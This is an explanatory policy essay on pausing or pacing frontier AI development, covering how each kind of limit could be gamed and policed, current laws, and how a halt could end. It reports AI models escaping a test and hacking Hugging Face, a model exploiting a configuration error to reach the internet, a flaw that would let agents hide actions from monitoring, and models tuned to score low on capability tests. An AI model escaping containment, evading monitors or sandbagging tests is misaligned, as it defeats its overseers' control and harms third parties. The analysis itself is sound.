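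AI products could be open to a cruder attack. Suppose a rule stops a product from accepting new users for a month if it gains more than 20,000 in a week. A rival could hire a network like the one Anthropic found, which had more than 20,000 accounts, and close the product to real new customers within a day. The regulator could prevent this by counting only verified users, or by giving the company a few days to remove fake accounts before the halt begins.

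If a trigger stops the whole industry, a company that has fallen behind could also set it off on purpose to stop the leaders. It could train a model specifically to do well on the tests behind a capability index, even if the model were not much more useful. Private tests would make this harder. Stopping only the company whose score jumped would remove the motive, but that company might then boast to investors that its model was powerful enough to need stopping. As in Shenzhen, investors might take reaching the limit as a sign of hidden value, even if the company did it on purpose.

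### Which limits are hardest to game?

| Limit | Easiest way around it | What policing requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on everything except serving customers | Stockpile data, or train on hidden chips | Checks that no other work is running |
| Waiting period | Use a rival's newest model, or hidden chips | A fingerprint of each model and records for all chips |
| Compute cap | Mislabel work, or buy it from outside | Records for all chips and a judgment on what each job was for |
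| Cap on each account | Open more accounts | Identity checks on customers |
| Trigger based on test scores | Make models score low | Private tests and access to internal models and training records |

A pause is the hardest to game because almost any research on the company's chips is a violation. Policing it may also take the fewest auditors, but it stops the most work. David (in Somerville) (2026), writing as a non-expert, reports in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking what data centers are doing aren't ready for use. If countries agreed on a training pause now, they would probably have to close their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to catch cheats. Better tools would let the data centers run again for permitted work, so spending money to police a narrower limit would preserve some of the work that a pause would stop.

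A waiting period is probably the hardest to game of the limits that let research continue. An auditor can count days, and the fingerprint identifies one exact version of a model, so a company can't start the clock with an early version and then use a later one. But the auditor still has to know what runs on every chip, so a waiting period is harder to police than it looks. A compute cap requires the same records, but also requires deciding what each job is for, and Larsen and Dean expect much of the trouble there. Combining the two limits would make mislabeling research less rewarding, since that research would have to use older models, but a company could still evade both with a hidden data center.

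Caps on accounts are cheap to run but easy to evade, though they still work inside a company or marketplace that knows who owns every agent. Triggers based on test scores are the easiest for a developer to game without outsiders noticing, because the developer controls both the model and most of the evidence about it. To check the scores, a regulator would need nearly as much inside access as a compute audit requires, and would still get a noisy measurement.

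The AI Futures Project thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to check how a company divides its computing power, provided the penalties are harsh. These measures would cost far less than a full audit and would work best against schemes that many employees have to know about. They would do little to resolve honest disagreements over whether an experiment counts as safety research.

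## Who would decide, and how would a halt end?

An exchange can halt trading automatically because every trade goes through its system, the index is public, and traders know beforehand how the market will reopen. No single operator runs AI development in this way. Companies train models in their own data centers and hold much of the evidence about their progress, and nobody has agreed on what a company would have to show before it could resume after a halt.

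AI has no central operator like a stock exchange, but a government could order each company to stop. It could count days or chip-hours instead of relying on a noisy capability index. An exchange's reopening procedure is harder to replace, because no known test can establish that a powerful model is safe.

### Automatic or discretionary

The main advantage of an automatic halt is speed. In 2010, CME's computers stopped trading in the E-mini during a fall too fast for any official to follow. Speed matters much more when AI agents are already breaking into someone's computers than during a training run that lasts months, when taking a week to decide does little harm. The case for automatic halts is therefore strongest for agents and single training runs, and weaker for a company's whole development program.

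An automatic rule is also predictable, so companies can plan for it, but they can rush to act before it triggers, as investors in money market funds did in March 2020. They have less reason to rush when officials decide case by case. Officials can also ask why progress has sped up, although METR could give only a rough answer to that question after eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

Automatic halts and halts ordered by officials can both go wrong. A badly chosen threshold keeps causing the same mistake until someone changes it. China's threshold halted its stock market twice in four days. An official may misjudge a model or favor a friend. An article in the newsletter Interconnects about the American government's dealings with Anthropic predicts that releases will be "judged on vibes by an executive branch with minimal technical talent."

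### Who can stop a model now

The American government has already imposed a partial halt on AI models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the government accepted Fable's release only after several rounds of negotiation, in which Anthropic had to explain how its classifiers made the model refuse dangerous requests.

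The White House also refused to let Anthropic give Mythos to more companies under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing important software. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* questions whether the White House had any legal authority to refuse. Anthropic complied, so nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded in June that the United States was able and willing to stop a frontier model from spreading, but had no clear answer on who should decide or what evidence should be enough. Neither intervention depended on how fast the models had improved.

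The main AI laws don't use speed as a trigger either. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Both thresholds are levels rather than rates of change. The larger developers must publish safety frameworks, and all covered developers must report serious incidents, but the law gives the state no power to halt training.

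New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law seems to follow the same pattern. It also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

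The EU AI Act comes closer to a power to halt. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, which is again a level rather than a rate of change. The European Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. This power covers models on the European market, so it would do little about a model that an American company used only for its own research.

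The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is voluntary. It asks companies for internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). None of these measures depends on the pace of AI progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord refers only vaguely to future laws, and Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was just "a start."

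As of December 2026, companies can halt their own work, and the American government can at least restrict who uses a model. Nobody runs an automatic halt triggered by the speed of AI development.

### What new powers would add

In June, according to Axios, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a deployment when outside assessments showed unacceptable risks. By November he also wanted it to be able to block training and internal use. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls."

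The extension to internal use matters because a company can do a lot with a model before releasing it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told Axios that unreleased models could leak to adversaries or be misused inside the company. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter.

It is unclear how much of this needs a new law. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require American companies to pace their development. It concedes that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, and that creating an agency that can compel audits may need an act of Congress. The group also suggests that the government might limit the supply of computing power through the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some control over industry for national defense.

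The June order is weak support for the group's view. An export control restricts who may access a technology, and limiting how much computing power an American company may use for research at home would go well beyond that. A company that had to give up months of progress would also have more reason to go to court than Anthropic had over Glasswing.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped part of its own training twice in 2026. In July, two of its models escaped from a closed test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the models had picked the company as a possible source of material for completing the test.

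OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided for each kind of work whether it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage based on trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the statement came out on 18 August, while smaller runs continued.

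OpenAI attributed the pause to the breach, early evidence that its coming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and rapid progress in its own research. The last reason concerns speed, but OpenAI attached no number to it, and no preset threshold caused the pause. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company did not answer a question about when the slowdown had begun. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell exactly what had triggered the halt or how long it had lasted.

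OpenAI's condition for resuming the largest run was just as vague. It wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended but did not say how much would be enough. By early September it was rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026).

Later that month a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October.

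The second escape suggests that the first repairs had missed something. OpenAI could act quickly and knew its own systems, advantages an outside regulator might have lacked. But it judged its own repairs. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and the safety group Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

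### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

The most automatic part of OpenAI's response applies to single activities. Software monitors the models as they work and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

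OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting the concern, so an agent might keep running for about an hour. At one action a second, it could take 3,600 actions in that time. A fully automatic stop would be faster, but every false alarm would also interrupt someone's work.

The monitoring is triggered by a suspicious act rather than a change in speed, but a speed limit could work the same way. A computer would raise the alarm, people would look for an innocent explanation, and the work would stop if they couldn't find one in time. Stopping by default would remove the temptation to let disputed work continue while people argue about it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

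### A test instead of an auction

A trading halt can end in an auction because the market needs a price, and an auction produces one. After a halt in AI, someone has to decide whether the models and the systems around them are safe enough to continue, which neither waiting longer nor taking more bids can settle.

OpenAI's breakout exercise is one possible readiness test. Suppose a company lets agents make 1,000 attempts to escape and none succeeds. If the true chance of success were 0.3 percent per attempt, the chance of seeing no escapes would be

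0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the test gives fairly good evidence that the chance is below 0.3 percent. But if the company then runs 100,000 similar tasks, a chance of 0.3 percent would mean 300 escapes. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles later work and that later models are no better at escaping. A model trained after the restart may well be better at it.

A halt could end after a fixed period, as a 15-minute trading halt does. Companies could plan for the end date, but it might arrive before the safeguards were ready. A halt that ends only when a company passes a test avoids this problem, but it could last forever if the test is too hard or the assessor never decides.

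Amodei's waiting period combines the two approaches because it ends on a set date unless an agency extends it, so the agency has to act to keep the limit in place. For a dangerous model, it may be safer to put the burden on the company, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts it on the staff who want to continue.

The restart can also happen in stages. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, and used smaller training runs to check its safeguards before attempting the largest. Similarly, American share futures now reopen shortly before the shares themselves.

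### Would progress leap afterward?

If chips and ideas accumulate during a halt, AI may improve suddenly when the halt ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls this potential an overhang, meaning how much leading companies could quickly improve their models if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

A leap requires two things. The limit must end suddenly, or companies must find a way around it, and they must also be able to recover the progress they missed. Write f(t) for the capability a company would have reached at time t without a halt, p for the length of the halt and k for the share of lost progress it quickly recovers. Its capability soon after the restart is then

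f(t − (1 − k)p)

If k is 1, the company catches up to where it would have been without the halt. If k is 0, it continues at its old rate and stays p behind. AI Impacts expects k to be somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

The invented index normally rises 1.25 points a month, so a one-year halt would prevent a 15-point rise. If k is one half, companies would regain 7.5 points soon after the restart. The hypothetical capability trigger had a threshold of 7.5 points in three months, so ending one halt could set off the next. Similarly, China's market reopened too close to its second threshold.

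AI progress seems unlikely to recover completely from a halt. A huge training run goes better if a company has recently done a slightly smaller one. Better models also speed up further progress by bringing in revenue, investment and skilled staff, and by helping with research. A halt would interrupt all of this, though less so if companies could keep selling their existing models and buying chips, as many current proposals would allow. AI Impacts doubts that history offers a good comparison, and OpenAI's pauses were too short and partial to provide one.

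A company that pauses alone would not both lose its full lead and make a full leap later, though critics of a halt often warn of both. The faster it catches up after the pause, the less of its lead it loses, but the larger the leap. If it recovers only partly, it would lose some of its lead and make a smaller leap.

### Raising the ceiling slowly

A limit on training could end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or the government repeals it out of fear after a foreign breakthrough. It could also end suddenly if passing a readiness test lifted the whole limit in one day. AI Impacts therefore suggests checking training runs for safety, or using a ceiling on computing power that rises gradually.

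For example, suppose a government freezes the computing power a company may use for research for a year. Meanwhile the company's chips multiply by 2.8, the growth rate that ronbodkin assumes. Lifting the freeze at once would let the company use 2.8 times as much computing power overnight. If the ceiling instead rose by 20 percent a month while the stock of chips kept growing at its old rate of about 9 percent a month, the company would need

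ln 2.8 / ln(1.20 / 1.09) ≈ 11 months

before it could use everything it had. A ceiling that rose by less than 9 percent a month would never catch up with the chips.

A slow restart gives people time to test each new model before the next one arrives, though researchers will still have the ideas they came up with during the halt. AI Impacts thinks this time is most valuable near dangerous capabilities, partly because people then know better what they are dealing with. Spreading two years of progress over two years would probably be safer than halting for two years and then making the same progress all at once.

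The problem is worse for international agreements, which could last years or decades and leave far more chips unused. The AI Futures Project warns that those chips could power a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed. Its plan for an international deal therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction." The group considers this measure less important for a limit within one country, which would probably be shorter.

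### Rivals at home and abroad

Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI policy group, said OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down, and that a pause had to cover the whole industry, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the field would have to coordinate on safety standards but said OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

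The same argument applies to countries. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

The AI Futures Project estimated in July that American models were about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would still need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. The estimate comes from people who favor a slowdown, and it depends on how much Chinese companies could do without new American work to copy.

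If China took 12 months to cover four to eight months of American progress, it would be moving at a third to two-thirds of the normal American pace. By this rough estimate, the United States could slow to half speed and keep about the same lead, but would lose half of it in six months of a full halt. China might move faster if American models kept improving, since it would have better ones to copy. Even so, the estimate supports slowing down rather than stopping if the United States acts alone.

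The group adds that racing ahead may not protect the lead either, because American companies can't yet keep out foreign state spies. A slowdown that gave them time to improve their security might leave the United States further ahead once the most powerful models arrived. If China still came close to dominance, the United States could speed up again. That plan needs a fast restart, which conflicts with the slow one needed to avoid a leap. If a rival were a few months behind, a ceiling that took 11 months to release a company's chips would be of little use.

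### Who gains, and what politics allows

Some critics suspect that leading AI companies want limits to keep out competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricting access to Mythos concentrates control over AI.

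The charge is most convincing for rules that require expensive tests or particular safeguards. Leicht points out that the classifiers that satisfied the government about Fable can't work for models anyone can download and modify, because users can train the safeguards out. Requiring such classifiers for release would favor companies that keep their models closed. A cap on the largest training runs would have the opposite effect, holding back the leaders while smaller companies caught up. AI Impacts counts this as a possible drawback, since more companies would be close to the frontier.

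Washington has mostly preferred voluntary measures. The executive order Trump signed in June asked for voluntary government access to models, according to the Miami Herald. Axios judged that month that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Pacing is also hard for a politician to support while, as Leicht complained in November, nobody knows what it would mean in practice.

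A modest rule that officials can explain and check probably has a better chance than a full halt. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government and companies start by testing verification methods without enforcing any limit, or by requiring companies to use 5 to 20 percent of their computing power for safety research. Either step would give auditors practice before an emergency without requiring any company to stop work.
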